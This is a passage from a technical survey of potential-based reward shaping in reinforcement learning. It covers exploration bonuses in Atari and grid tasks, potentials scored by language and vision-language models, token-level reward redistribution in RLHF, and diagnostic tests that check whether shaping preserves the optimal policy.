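| Method | α = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | α = 0.02, γ = 0.995 | α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 | Training needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 35.9 | failed | failed | – |
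| Raw bonus | 37.3 | 60.5 | 62.0 | 6.07 |
| PBIM | 37.1 | failed | failed | – |
| PBIM, normalized | 36.4 | 51.8 | 51.2 | 1.26 |
| GRM, D = 10 | 37.4 | 37.6 | 37.6 | 1.18 |
| GRM, D = 10, normalized | 36.8 | 37.1 | 38.0 | 1.19 |
| GRM, D = 1 | 36.2 | failed | 35.7 | 5.86 |
| GRM, D = 1, normalized | 36.9 | 36.3 | 37.5 | 1.67 |

With the raw bonus, agents in the two harder settings solved the task but took over 20 steps more than necessary. A delay of 10 steps removed nearly all of these extra steps and also sped up learning. Normalized PBIM removed less than half of them, even though its optimal policy is the same. PBIM without normalization failed completely in these settings. At γ = 0.995, a bonus from the first step of a 640-step episode is later deducted at about 25 times its original size.

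These numbers appear to come from one training run for each method and setting, with 16 copies of the environment in parallel, so they don't show how much results vary between runs. D = 1 failed in the middle setting but not the hardest one, which suggests that the variation might be considerable.

The paper also tested cliff walking, in which the agent has to cross a grid without stepping off a cliff along its bottom edge. The agents used tabular Q-learning and didn't need a bonus, so the experiment tested whether an unhelpful RND bonus would distract them. The RND network was deliberately made to learn slowly, because otherwise the bonus would have faded to almost nothing and become harmless. Agents without a bonus learned the shortest route in about 500 episodes, while those with the raw bonus needed about 4,000 to reach similar rewards. Over ten runs, agents with D = 1 and agents without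 a bonus always learned the shortest route, which takes 13 moves. Agents with D = 10 and no normalization took the longest routes.

These learners observed only their position, not how much bonus they had collected, so the proof doesn't guarantee that they find the shortest route. With D = 1, the only hidden information is the previous bonus, which may be why this version was the most reliable here. With a longer delay, the deduction depends on a bonus from many moves earlier.

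In a longer version, with 50 squares between the two sides, the final routes of all eight methods, including the one without a bonus, differed by about one step on average, even though a bonus should have been more useful there. The evidence that conversion speeds up learning therefore comes mainly from DoorKey.

### Montezuma's Revenge

Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game with very rare rewards, and the RND bonus helps agents make progress in it. The bonus also has a known side effect in this game, called "dancing with skulls", in which agents keep seeking out danger. Forbes and colleagues used the game to test whether the earlier methods work in long episodes, and none of them did better than the raw RND bonus.

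PBIM agents never scored a point. An episode can last 4,500 steps, and the discount factor for bonuses was 0.99, so the final deduction can be more than 10^19 times the size of an early bonus. After deductions of this size, the network almost always chose to stand still. Forbes and colleagues ran each version of PBIM only once, but more runs would be unlikely to help because the deductions can grow this large in any run.

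Shorter delays worked better, and D = 1 worked best. It avoids the enormous deductions, but agents trained with it still scored significantly lower than agents trained with the raw bonus, both with and without normalization.

Forbes and colleagues adapted PIES by fading the weight of the RND bonus to zero over the first half of training. Agents did well at first, but their scores fell sharply as the weight approached zero and didn't recover in the second half. The difference between their final scores and those with the raw bonus was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). Apparently the agents still depended on the bonus when it disappeared. A smaller bonus also helped in another test, so the good early scores may mean only that the usual RND bonus is too large for this game.

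### Correcting only harmful bonuses

PBIM and GRM make the agent's total bonus independent of its current and future actions, which is more than policy invariance requires. For example, adding the task reward a second time doubles every return, so the optimal policy stays the same. Forbes and colleagues prove that GRM can't represent this bonus, because the added reward depends on the agent's actions.

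Their own method, action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), changes a bonus only when it would reverse a comparison between actions. The agent keeps separate value estimates for the task reward and the bonus. Let V_E(s) be the expected task return of the current policy and V_I(s) its expected bonus return. For an action a, let Q_E(s, a) be the expected task return. Its combined value is

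Q_E(s, a) + F + γV_I(s'),

and the program compares this with V_E(s) + V_I(s), the combined value of the current policy.

- If the action's task return is lower than the policy's, the program reduces the bonus as far as necessary to keep the combined value at least a tiny amount ε below the policy's.
- If the action's task return is equal or higher, the program raises the bonus as far as necessary to bring the combined value up to the policy's.

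In the milestone example, suppose the agent's policy is to go straight from B to the goal, which has a combined value of 1. The detour has a task return of 0.81 and a bonus of 0.5, so its combined value is 1.31. ADOPS cuts the bonus to just under 0.19, which makes the detour slightly worse than the direct route. It would leave a bonus of 0.1 unchanged.

Suppose the agent takes the detour once before finishing. This policy has a combined value of 1.31, while going straight to the goal is worth only 1, so ADOPS adds 0.31 to the direct route. The two choices are then tied, and the agent has no immediate reason to switch. But if it sometimes goes straight, the direct route has an above-average task return and the detour a below-average one, so the program places the detour below the policy's combined value. The proof relies on this by assuming that the learning algorithm never settles on a policy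 if one that differs in a single action would do better in such a comparison.

Forbes and colleagues also describe an ideal version that uses the optimal value functions instead of the current policy's. Nobody knows those functions in advance, so the practical version uses the agent's estimates. The practical version works in tasks that never end and allows bonuses that depend on later actions.

Errors in the estimates can suppress exploration. Suppose the agent has never tried an action, and its network slightly underestimates the action's task return. If this puts the estimate below the policy's average, ADOPS removes any advantage the bonus would have given the action, and the agent may never discover the error. A variant called ADOPES therefore leaves the bonus unchanged at first and phases in the correction during training, as the estimates become more accurate.

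In Montezuma's Revenge, ADOPS and its variants scored significantly higher than PIES, GRM and PBIM. Over 20 runs, ADOPES also scored significantly higher than the raw RND bonus (p = 0.038). A version of ADOPES with half the usual bonus learned faster than the others. These scores show that agents can benefit from a bonus throughout training while the program corrects it, but not that the agents found an optimal policy or that the network's estimates were accurate enough for the proof to apply.

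### What each repair assumes

The table applies the three approaches to the milestone example, where the bonus for the detour is 0.5 and the agent should go straight to the goal.

| Treatment of the bonus | Straight to the goal | Detour through A |
|---|---|---|
| Raw bonus | 1 | 1.31 |
| Fading weight, now 0.3 | 1 | 0.96 |
| Subtraction within the episode | 1 | 0.81 |
| ADOPS with accurate estimates | 1 | just under 1 |

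Fading requires the fewest assumptions about the bonus. The bonus can depend on history or on later actions, because it eventually has no influence. Once it is gone, the agent must be able to manage without it and have enough training left to correct what it has learned. The designer has to choose the schedule before knowing when the agent will be ready. In the milestone example, any weight below 0.38 is safe, but finding this limit requires knowing the returns of both routes.

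Subtracting the bonuses later restores every episode's original return and allows the bonus to continue throughout training. A nearly optimal policy for the shaped reward is therefore also nearly optimal for the task. The episode has to end or last long enough for the bonuses to be subtracted, and a one-step learner has to observe the bonuses not yet subtracted. With a delay of D steps, adding the last D bonuses to the learner's state is enough. PBIM requires only one extra number, the accumulated bonus adjusted for discounting, but this number can become very large in long episodes.

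ADOPS avoids large deductions but offers less protection to an agent that stops short of the optimum. In the example, the detour lowers task return by 0.19 but shaped return by only ε, which was one ten-millionth in the Montezuma experiments. An agent can't reliably detect such a small difference with a neural network, so it might keep taking the detour even if the optimal policy has not changed. A designer could choose a larger ε to make the difference easier to learn, but this would remove more of the bonus.

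## Potentials scored by language and vision-language models

A language model can estimate how close an agent is to its goal from a description, and a vision-language model (VLM) can do so from an image. Either model's output may vary between calls with the same question, and it can also change with the question's wording. Policy invariance still holds if the program uses the outputs to assign each state one fixed score and adds only the discounted difference between successive states' scores to the task reward. Several recent methods cite the 1999 theorem but add a term that does not have this form.

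### Random scores

Suppose a model gives state s the score Φ(s) on average, but each answer has an independent random error with variance σ². If the program stores the score when the agent arrives in a state and subtracts the same number when the agent leaves, the errors cancel along with the scores, as the random potentials did in Devlin and Kudenko's maze.

The program might instead query the model again when the agent leaves a state. If the second score has the same mean as the first, the expected shaping term is still γΦ(s') − Φ(s), so the optimal policies stay the same. But the errors no longer cancel. Each term includes γ times the error for the next state and a separate error for the current state, so its variance is (1 + γ²)σ².

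The table compares three ways of asking, with γ = 0.99.

| When the program asks for a score | Variance of one shaping term | Variance of the discounted sum over an endless run |
|---|---|---|
| Once per state, for all of training | 0 | 0 |
| Once per visit | 1.98σ² | σ² |
| On arrival and again on departure | 1.98σ² | 99.5σ² |

In the first row, the model's first answer for a state, including its error, becomes that state's potential. The program must therefore recognize a state when the agent returns to it. Images rarely repeat exactly, but a neural network fitted to the model's answers can supply the potential instead.

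If scores range from 0 to 1 and σ is 0.1, scoring each visit twice gives the sum of the shaping terms a standard deviation of about 1, as large as a typical reward for reaching the goal. A learner that uses complete returns then needs many more runs to tell good behavior from bad. A one-step learner uses only one term at a time, so storing a score for each visit doesn't reduce its noise, but it does protect the learner if the two scores have different averages.

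### Scores that depend on the prompt

A prompt may label one state as "before" a move and another as "after" it. Suppose the model scores any state higher by b when it is labeled "after". Every move to a nonterminal state then earns an extra γb. In the three-state example with γ = 0.99, an agent that loops forever collects a discounted total of 99b from this bias, so looping beats finishing once b exceeds about 0.01, or one percentage point on a scale from 0 to 1.

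If the prompt used to score the state the agent is leaving also names the agent's next move, the program subtracts more for moves that the model rates highly, which steers the agent away from them. If the prompt lists the agent's earlier steps, a stored score still cancels in the complete return, but a one-step learner needs the same history as input.

When an answer contains no readable number, programs often substitute a default such as 0. If this happens equally often on arrival and departure, it lowers both average scores for a state by the same amount and does not change the optimal policy. Suppose instead that, in the original three-state example with γ = 0.9, a tenth of the departure answers are unreadable and all the arrival answers are readable. Finishing from B is then worth 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 on average. Looping forever is worth −1.8 plus a tenth of the discounted potentials the agent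 passes through, or about −0.47, so the agent loops.

Dropping the whole shaping term after a failed answer is safe only if every move has the same chance of failure. If failures are more common on backward steps, the agent escapes some of the penalties for those steps. The program can avoid all these problems by storing the score it used when the agent arrived in a state, even a default, and subtracting that score when the agent leaves.

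### Judgments that form a cycle

Comparing two states is often easier for a model than scoring one. A program could give the agent a reward of 1 when the model ranks the new state above the old one and −1 when it ranks it below. These rewards may not be derivable from any potential.

Suppose a robot has to open a drawer, and the model compares three situations.

| State | Drawer open by | Gripper's distance from the handle |
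|---|---|---|
| Closed | 0 cm | 0 cm |
| Ajar | 2 cm | 5 cm |
| Open | 4 cm | 10 cm |

The model compares the drawer positions first, but it can't detect differences of less than 3 cm in the images. If it detects no difference, it ranks the state with the gripper closer to the handle higher. It therefore ranks Closed above Ajar and Ajar above Open. It can detect the difference between Closed and Open, and it ranks Open higher. A potential that matched these rankings would have to satisfy Φ(Closed) > Φ(Ajar) > Φ(Open) > Φ(Closed), which is impossible. An agent that can move between these states earns 1 on every step by cycling from Open to Ajar to Closed and back to Open, for a discounted total of 10 at γ = 0.9.

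Consistent judgments can also reward an agent for going in circles. If the model ranks the states Closed, Ajar, Open from worst to best, an agent that advances in two steps and returns in one receives a discounted total of 1 + 0.9 − 0.81 = 1.09 on its first lap. The rewards depend only on the direction of each change, so one large step back subtracts no more than a small step forward adds.

The remedy is to fit one score to each state and use the differences between those scores. The usual method is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each state a score r and predicts that a judge will prefer state i to state j with probability

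exp(rᵢ) / (exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ)).

If the three circular judgments occur equally often, the best fit gives all three states the same score. This flat potential gives no guidance, but it also creates no incentive to loop. With other data, the fitted scores may put states in the wrong order. They still define a potential, so the mistakes can slow learning without changing the optimal policies.

### Learning a potential from images

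Müller and Kudenko's VLM-PBRS uses this approach. The agent first explores without guidance for 10,000 steps. Every 4,000 steps after that, the program draws 20 random pairs of images from the agent's experience. A small VLM receives each pair with a short goal, such as opening a drawer. It describes what the images have in common and how they differ with respect to the goal, then outputs which image is closer to the goal or that there is no difference.

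The program fits a Bradley-Terry score r(s) to these answers with a neural network, and the potential is

Φ(s) = 0.9 / (1 + exp(−r(s))),

or zero if s is terminal. The limit of 0.9 keeps the potential below the goal reward of 1, so a move into a goal that ends the episode still has a positive shaped reward. A million training steps require only about 5,000 comparisons. Any randomness in the VLM's answers affects the data for the network, but the network itself gives the same image the same score until the next update.

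Müller and Kudenko tested the method on four tasks from Meta-World, in which a simulated robot arm manipulates objects on a table, and three from Franka Kitchen, which has a more cluttered scene. The agent received a reward of 1 for every step on which the object was in its goal position. They compared the method mainly with RL-VLM-F, which learns from the same kind of image comparisons but uses the learned score directly as a reward. To make the comparison fair, they added the task reward to that score and used the same prompts for both methods.

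This difference matters when the network's scores are wrong. Suppose γ is 0.99, the goal is 50 steps away, and the network wrongly scores the current state 0.9 but the goal and the states on the way there only 0.2. If the raw scores are added to the reward, staying put forever is worth 0.9/0.01 = 90, while going to the goal and staying there is worth about 80. If the scores are used as a potential, staying put is worth −Φ(s) and going to the goal is worth about 60 − Φ(s), so going is still better despite the error.

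To test how good a VLM's judgments were, Müller and Kudenko took 100 images from expert runs of each task and had the VLM compare all 10,000 ordered pairs, so it saw every two images in both orders. They counted an image as better if the object was closer to its goal position, and used the gripper's distance from the object to break ties. Always choosing the same side would have been right 49.5% of the time.

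| Task | VLM chose the second image | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Button press | 80.9% | 59.4% |
| Window open | 93.6% | 54.7% |
| Drawer open | 93.4% | 47.7% |
| Door open | 88.6% | 48.5% |
| Microwave | 39.5% | 75.3% |
| Top burner | 40.8% | 70.2% |
| Light switch | 55.9% | 60.4% |

Ovis2, the VLM used for the first four tasks, strongly favored the second image in a pair, but the other VLM, Qwen3-VL, did not. This bias would seriously distort the rewards in a program that always showed the old state first and gave the agent a reward of 1 or −1 based on the answer. On the window task, the average reward over all pairs would be about 0.87 per move, for forward and backward moves alike. VLM-PBRS draws its pairs at random, so each image is equally likely to come first or second. The bias then produces contradictory labels, which bring the two images' scores closer together without favoring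 either image.

On the window task, the labels can be more useful than their 54.7% accuracy suggests. The VLM chose the first image only 639 times, but the overall accuracy implies that more than 80% of those choices were correct. When both orders of a pair contribute to the fit, those few choices determine which image gets the higher score.

### Results with good, poor and reversed labels

VLM-PBRS learned faster than the task reward alone on all five tasks where the VLM was more accurate than chance. On the button task, it outperformed a dense reward that people designed using information hidden from the agent. RL-VLM-F did about as well as VLM-PBRS on the window and microwave tasks but interfered with learning on the button, burner and light-switch tasks. Müller and Kudenko measured discounted task return, so the results reflect how quickly the agents reached the goal and whether they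 stayed there, as well as whether they succeeded.

RL-VLM-F did well on the window task with 54.7% correct labels and badly on the burner task with 70.2%, so label accuracy doesn't explain where it failed. When the score is used as a reward, a few states with scores that are much too high may harm learning more than many small errors elsewhere.

On the drawer and door tasks, where the VLM did no better than chance, VLM-PBRS was slightly better than the task reward alone, and its returns never fell below that baseline. A stricter test on the door task replaced the VLM with labels of known accuracy and trained 20 agents at each level. Accuracy of at least 60% made learning more efficient. With every label reversed, the potential was highest where the agent had made the least progress. Agents with mostly wrong labels tended to start worse than unshaped agents, but even those with fully reversed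 labels learned to optimize the task reward and eventually outperformed the unshaped agents.

This is good evidence that a misleading potential doesn't necessarily trap the agent. It is less clear why reversed labels helped in the end. Müller and Kudenko suggest more efficient exploration. Since the potential is positive everywhere, it could act like the optimistic starting values in Wiewiora's equivalence, which encourage an agent to try more actions. The agents also had different replay buffers. By default, the unshaped agents' buffer held a million transitions and the shaped agents' held 200,000. RL-VLM-F also used the smaller buffer, so this doesn't affect the comparison between the two VLM methods.

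Every episode ran for a fixed number of steps, 500 in Meta-World and 280 in Franka Kitchen, even if the agent reached the goal early. The formula for Φ sets terminal states to zero, but the paper doesn't specify whether the last step counts as terminal or whether the learner continues from its value estimate there. These two choices have to match, as explained for time limits. A mismatch would cause an error of at most 0.9 on one step per episode. Spread over all visits, this amounts to roughly 0.3 at most in discounted return, compared with 100 for keeping the object in place forever, so it probably had little effect on these results.

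### Which theorem covers the replay buffer

Müller and Kudenko cite Devlin and Kudenko's theorem on changing potentials to argue that they can keep updating the network without biasing the agent. Bahrpeyma objects that the theorem doesn't cover the way they recompute the shaping rewards in the replay buffer after each update. The theorem concerns rewards calculated from the potentials in force when the agent arrived in a state and when it left.

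The policy invariance guarantee depends on whether the program refreshes both potentials of a stored transition. Refreshing only the arrival state's potential would break the pairing. Bahrpeyma finds the description unclear on this point and treats the guarantee as an open question.

The published algorithm strongly suggests that the program refreshes the potentials of both states. For each transition, the buffer holds the two states, the action and the combined reward. It has no separate entry for the departure state's old potential, which the program would need if it refreshed only the other potential. The algorithm recomputes the shaping rewards with the updated network, and the paper defines a shaping reward with the same Φ at both ends. Only the code could confirm this, since the algorithm stores the images in another buffer and doesn't specify how the program matches them to states.

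Bahrpeyma is therefore right that the paper relies on the wrong theorem, but the 1999 theorem covers each version of the potential. Neither theorem shows that the learner will converge while the versions keep changing, and Müller and Kudenko list this as a possible obstacle.

### Progress functions written by a language model

A language model can also supply a plan or formula before training, so that the program doesn't have to consult the model during training. Bahrpeyma cites Bhambri and colleagues (2024) as an example of turning a language model's plans or heuristics into intermediate guidance. The policy invariance theorem applies to a plan if the potential measures progress through the plan and the learner observes the current step.

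*Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to write the potential as a Python function. GPT-4o divides a task into subtasks, such as "move to object" and "grasp object", and writes code that identifies the current subtask from the state. The potential is the number of completed subtasks plus the completed fraction of the current one. The method adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to a success bonus. Unlike the generated reward code discussed earlier, this code can't add an arbitrary bonus, because the method uses its output only as a potential.

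The paper's example function for a pick-and-place task shows how much this matters. Following the code gives these scores.

| Situation | Potential |
|---|---|
| Gripper more than 30 cm from the object | 0 at any distance |
| Gripper near the object, 10 cm above the object's starting height | 1.2, even if the gripper is empty |
| Object lifted 1 cm, 30 cm from the goal | −27 |
| Object 24 cm from its start, 8 cm from the goal | 2.67 |
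| Object at the goal | 1 |

The first subtask gives no guidance because the code divides the gripper's distance from the object by its distance from the object's starting position, and these two distances are equal until the object moves. The −27 comes from dividing by the distance the object has moved instead of the object's initial distance from the goal. The last row is low because the code sets the total to 1 on completion, although the earlier subtasks alone should count for 3.

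An agent that received these scores as rewards would earn more by holding the object near the goal than by placing it at the goal. In the difference form, finishing from 8 cm away gives a shaping reward of 0.99 − 2.67 = −1.68, but the agent has already received credit for the high potential on the way to that position, so the optimal policy doesn't change.

When Zhang and colleagues used the progress score directly as a reward, success rose and then fell, while the reward kept rising. Training was stable with the difference form. On two of the harder tasks, the full method succeeded nearly 100% of the time, and the other methods less than 15%. The policy also received a description of the current subtask, and training was slower without it, so the potential doesn't account for all of the gain.

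The paper also argues that the potential speeds up learning by bringing the starting values closer to the optimal ones. Wiewiora's equivalence supports this only if the potential resembles the optimal values. A potential that falls from about 1 to −27 when the robot lifts the object has the opposite effect, because it gives a necessary step a very low starting value that the learner must correct through experience. The example function also uses the object's starting position, which is not among the observations the paper lists for the learner, so a one-step learner may be unable to cancel the potential exactly, as with a hidden subgoal count.

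### Different discounts for rewards and returns

*World Potential Model* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to measure the progress of agents that act through text. For each task, a model reads one successful run and writes a list of milestones, each with a number between 0 and 1. During training, a second model reads the agent's history and picks the milestone that matches the agent's progress. The potential is that milestone's number.

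Seven models were tested in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks, and ScienceWorld, a set of science tasks. The models correctly judged which of two histories showed more progress 92.5% of the time on average, but picked the right milestone only 74.7% of the time. Picking a milestone is harder because there are more possible answers, but it gives each history a single score, so the results can't form a cycle.

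The shaping term has the difference form with γ = 0.99, but the program discounts rewards by 0.9405 per step when it sums them, so the later potentials don't cancel. The return from a given step includes an extra 0.0495 times the potential one step later, 0.0495·0.9405 times the next one, and so on. An agent that stays at potential Φ forever collects about 0.83Φ from these extra terms.

Suppose an agent has reached a potential of 0.9. It can stay there until the run ends and fail, or take a 20-step detour that lowers the potential to 0 and then succeeds. Both choices share a deduction of 0.9. Without that deduction, the detour is worth about 0.62, including the potential of 1 that the program keeps at the end of a successful run. Staying is worth about 0.75, so the agent prefers to stay and fail.

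Zhao and colleagues state that their method is not the classical policy-invariant construction. They chose the smaller discount so that the return would favor early and lasting progress. Their method had a higher success rate than GRPO trained on outcomes alone in all six comparisons, by an average of 5.1 percentage points. They didn't test a version with equal discounts, so it isn't clear whether the gains depended on giving up the cancellation.

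### Rewards for parts of a response

When people train a language model from human preferences, a reward model usually gives one score to each complete response. Chan and colleagues (2024) divide this score among the tokens, the short pieces of text that the model writes one at a time. Bahrpeyma classifies this as redistribution rather than shaping, because it moves the original reward to different steps without adding to the total.

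Redistribution can still satisfy the 1999 theorem if there is no discounting and each token's share depends only on the text so far. The running total of the shares is then a potential. Giving each share early and subtracting it from the final score is the same as adding Φ(s') − Φ(s) with a final potential of zero.

This no longer works if the shares depend on what the model writes later. Suppose two endings of a response both lead to a total score of 1. With the first ending, the program assigns 0.8 to the opening and 0.2 to the ending, and with the second it does the reverse. A learner that judges each ending only by the rewards from that point onward would value the first at 0.2 and the second at 0.8, although the two responses are equally good. Comparing complete returns avoids this error, but then the redistribution no longer helps the learner identify which part of the response earned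 the score.

Chu (2026), in *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, claims policy invariance for the method MeRLa. Before the main training, a small network learns from pairs of better and worse responses on 64 groups of tasks. It then scores each complete response, and MeRLa adds 0.3 times this score to the ordinary reward. A penalty during the network's training encourages scores that can be written as a sum of potential differences over the tokens.

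The proof goes wrong at the end of the response. Without discounting, the differences in potential add up to the potential of the finished response minus the potential of the prompt. This total depends on the policy, because the last state is the response the policy chose. Chu argues that it doesn't, because it involves only the first and last states. Suppose one response has an ordinary reward of 1.0 and an added score of 0, and another has 0.8 and 1. The totals are 1.0 and 1.8, so the second response now ranks higher.

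The penalty can't prevent shaping from changing the optimal policy, because any score for a complete response can be written as a sum of potential differences if the finished response is allowed to have a nonzero potential. The small penalty that Chu reports at the end of training is therefore no evidence of policy invariance.

MeRLa improved GRPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow instructions, from 84.3% to 90.8%, and its accuracy on MATH from 44.5% to 53.4%. These gains suggest that the added score changes which responses the model prefers, because with a final potential of zero, GRPO's normalization would have removed the effect of shaping. MeRLa is better described as a second reward model that happened to help on these tests. Chu also claims that MeRLa can't reduce expected performance because it preserves the optimal policy, but this wouldn't follow even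 if the invariance proof were correct.

### Potentials for each turn of an agent

Language-model agents often work in turns, such as a search, a command or a message to a user. In recent papers on this setting, "shaping" means several different things. *UserRL* (2025) trains agents that talk to users and describes its method as turn-level reward shaping. It replaces the environment's reward for each turn with equal amounts, discounted sums of future rewards or an exponential transformation, none of which is a potential difference.

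*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) scores each turn by estimating the return that follows. This estimate depends on both the situation and the agent's action, so a program that used it as a potential would need the correction for action-dependent potentials. If the program instead added up the scores as rewards, it would risk the padding seen in reasoning training.

*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) comes much closer to meeting the theorem's conditions. A program or language model extracts intermediate results from a reference solution, and the potential is how many of these the agent has reached. The reward for each segment of the agent's work is the increase in this number. There is no discounting, so repeating a result earns nothing. An agent that reaches the final answer by another route gets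 credit for all the intermediate results, so it has no reason to follow the reference solution.

Fu and colleagues deliberately depart from the theorem by letting the agent keep its credit for partial progress when an attempt fails. They prove that the optimal policies still match those for the outcome reward if some policy reaches the goal with probability 1, because that policy collects every available point. The condition can fail in a task that involves chance. Suppose a risky plan earns all 10 available points half the time and nothing otherwise, while a safe plan always earns 8 points but never reaches the goal. The agent prefers the safe plan because it earns 8 points on average, compared with 5 for the risky plan.

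The condition holds in principle for a math problem, because a model that always wrote the correct solution would always succeed. But a model that can't yet do this may face the same choice between a risky attempt and safe partial credit. The proof covers only the optimal policies, not how the others rank.

Rewarding partial progress lets the agent learn from failed attempts. If a task requires 50 intermediate results and the agent obtains each with probability 0.8 once it has the earlier ones, it succeeds about once in 70,000 attempts. With only an outcome reward, it learns nothing from the rest. In experiments on synthetic tasks, the number of attempts needed with outcome rewards grew exponentially with task length, and the advantage of rewarding partial progress also grew. On math problems that the model almost never solved at first, training on outcomes made no progress, while rewarding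 partial progress raised the success rate.

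## Checks for a lost guarantee

A proof covers the shaping term as written in the paper, but the agent learns from the rewards it receives after clipping, normalization and storage. A designer can check those rewards against the theorem or check how the agent behaves. The trajectory, loop and fit tests below check the rewards, and they follow from the theory but are not established practice. Bahrpeyma lists automated checks for potential-based structure, terminal states and profitable loops among the field's open problems. Published experiments include several of the behavioral tests, such as giving the agent deliberately bad advice.

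### The trajectory test

The program records every shaping term as the learner receives it, along with the potential of each state when the learner reaches it. For an episode of T steps, the discounted sum of the shaping terms should be γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The table shows this check for one run of the three-state example, where the sum should be −Φ(A) = −1.

| Move | Discount | Difference form | Discount omitted |
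|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| B to A | 0.9 | −1.1 | −1 |
| A to B | 0.81 | 0.8 | 1 |
| B to G | 0.729 | −2 | −2 |
| Discounted sum | | −1 | −0.55 |

The sum has to use the learner's discount factor. Without discounting, the last column also adds up to −1, so the faulty rule passes the check.

The formula holds even if the last state has a nonzero potential, so the program should log the boundary term γ^T Φ(s_T) separately and check that it is zero at true endings. At a time limit, the shaping terms alone are not enough to determine which potential is right.

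It also helps to start the sum at later steps. With a fixed potential, the sum from any given state to the end of the episode should be the same on every visit. In the subgoal example, every episode has the correct total, but the remaining sum from state X is −1 if the agent has passed the subgoal and 0 if it hasn't, which shows that the potential depends on history the state doesn't include. With look-ahead advice, the remaining sum depends on the next action, which is a sign that the agent needs the correction.

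### The loop test

Some shaping terms, such as reward code written by a language model, come without a potential. Jenner and colleagues provide the theory for testing such terms. They treat states as points in a graph and moves as arrows between them. A potential assigns a number to each point, and its discounted gradient, γΦ(s') − Φ(s), assigns a number to each arrow. The return of a run corresponds to a line integral, the sum of a field along a path.

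A reward is called conservative if all endless runs from the same state have the same discounted sum. For bounded rewards, this is provably true exactly when the reward is the gradient of some bounded potential Φ. The common sum from state s is −Φ(s), so one can work out an unknown potential from the runs. A terminal state counts as one that the agent re-enters forever for no reward.

Loops are the easiest endless runs to calculate. If one lap of n moves has the discounted sum L, repeating it forever gives

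L + γ^n L + γ^(2n) L + … = L/(1 − γ^n).

Every loop through s and every route from s to the end of the episode must give the same number, −Φ(s). The table shows this for state B, assuming the agent can also wait there for a step.

| Course of action from B | Difference form | Discount omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Loop through A forever | −0.38/0.19 = −2 | −0.1/0.19 = −0.53 |
| Wait in B forever | −0.2/0.1 = −2 | 0/0.1 = 0 |
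| Go to G | −2 | −2 |

The correct shaping term gives −2 three times. The faulty one gives three different numbers, so no potential can produce it.

The check should include the exits. Without the option to wait, the only loop is between A and B, and the faulty rule is consistent there. On those two states, it is a valid shaping term for another potential, −0.53 for A and 0.53 for B. But that potential implies a penalty of 0.53 for the move to G, and the rule gives a penalty of 2.

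Searching for loops with a positive total cannot replace this comparison. With the discount omitted, the loop from B has a negative total but is still better than finishing. A valid shaping term can also have positive loops. If Φ(A) = −2 and Φ(B) = −1, a lap from A earns 0.38, but looping earns no more in the long run than any other course of action from A.

In a small task, a program can list the loops of states. In a larger one, it can call the shaping function on a made-up sequence of states without running an agent. If the function stores information during an episode, the sequence should include several laps of the loop, because a one-time bonus affects only the first lap.

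### The fit test

In the fit test, the designer checks single transitions, because errors can cancel in a total. The designer plots the delivered shaping term for each transition against γΦ(s') − Φ(s) and fits a line. If the program is correct, every point lies on a line through the origin with slope 1. A different slope is harmless, because it only multiplies the potential by a constant. A nonzero intercept adds a fixed reward per step, which can change the optimal policy if episodes vary in length.

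A close fit does not show that the guarantee holds. For the three moves in the three-state example, a fitted line with slope 1.07 and intercept 0.15 explains 99.98% of the variation in the shaping term without the discount. Yet with the goal reward of 1, this shaping term makes the agent loop forever.

The designer should therefore look at the residual itself,

F − [γΦ(s') − Φ(s)].

Here the residual is 0.2 for entering B, 0.1 for entering A and 0 for entering G. It is always a tenth of the next state's potential, which indicates that the discount is missing. If the residual never exceeds ε in size, the best policy with shaping falls short of the true optimum by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, residuals of up to 0.01 could therefore reduce the return by as much as 2, which is more than a typical goal reward.

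If the potential is unknown, the program can also fit it by choosing the state values that minimize the squared residuals. For the faulty rule, the best values are about 0.91 for A and 1.97 for B, which leave residuals of 0.14, 0.15 and −0.03 on the three moves.

The potential of terminal states has to stay at zero in this fit, unlike in Chu's penalty for MeRLa. A fit to a single run that never repeats a state is uninformative, because each new state's potential can be set to match any bonus for entering it. The fitted potential should therefore also predict the shaping terms on moves left out of the fit.

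The table shows what it takes to detect some of the less obvious faults.

| Fault | Trajectory test | Fit test |
|---|---|---|
| Nonzero terminal potential | Separate look at the boundary term | No sign of the fault unless the fit fixes this potential at zero |
| Subgoal count hidden from the learner | Sums that start in the middle of an episode | A new potential fitted to the learner's observations alone |
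| Latest potential used at both ends | Potentials recorded on arrival | Potentials recorded on arrival |
| Replay buffer refreshes only the arrival potential | Rewards taken from the buffer, in their original order | Rewards taken from the buffer |
| Potential kept at a time limit but value dropped | No sign of the fault | No sign of the fault |

### Distances that ignore shaping

Researchers who learn reward functions from data need to compare them, but two reward functions can look very different and still favor the same behavior. A useful measure of distance therefore has to ignore potential-based shaping. The same measure can test a shaping term F, since the distance between the original reward R and the shaped reward R + F should be zero if F is potential-based.

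*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced the first of these measures, EPIC. It converts each reward function into a standard form,

R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')],

where S, S' and A are states and an action drawn independently from fixed distributions. If we insert γΦ(s') − Φ(s) for R, everything cancels and the result is zero for every transition. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two converted rewards and reports √((1 − ρ)/2). This distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. As *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains, it is a pseudometric, because two rewards with different numbers can be at distance zero.

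The conversion is a useful test by itself, and it does not require knowing the potential. If we apply it to the shaping term without the discount and weight the three states equally, it gives 0.1 for entering B, 0 for entering A and −0.1 for entering G. These values are the residual from the fit test minus its average.

The final distance is less useful here. It is only about 0.15 between the task reward and the faulty shaped reward, even though the agent now loops forever. The calculation weights all nine pairs of states equally, including impossible moves such as A to G, while the agent's only choice is what to do in B. EPIC also ignores constants, so it does not detect a fixed bonus per step unless the data include terminal states with zero reward.

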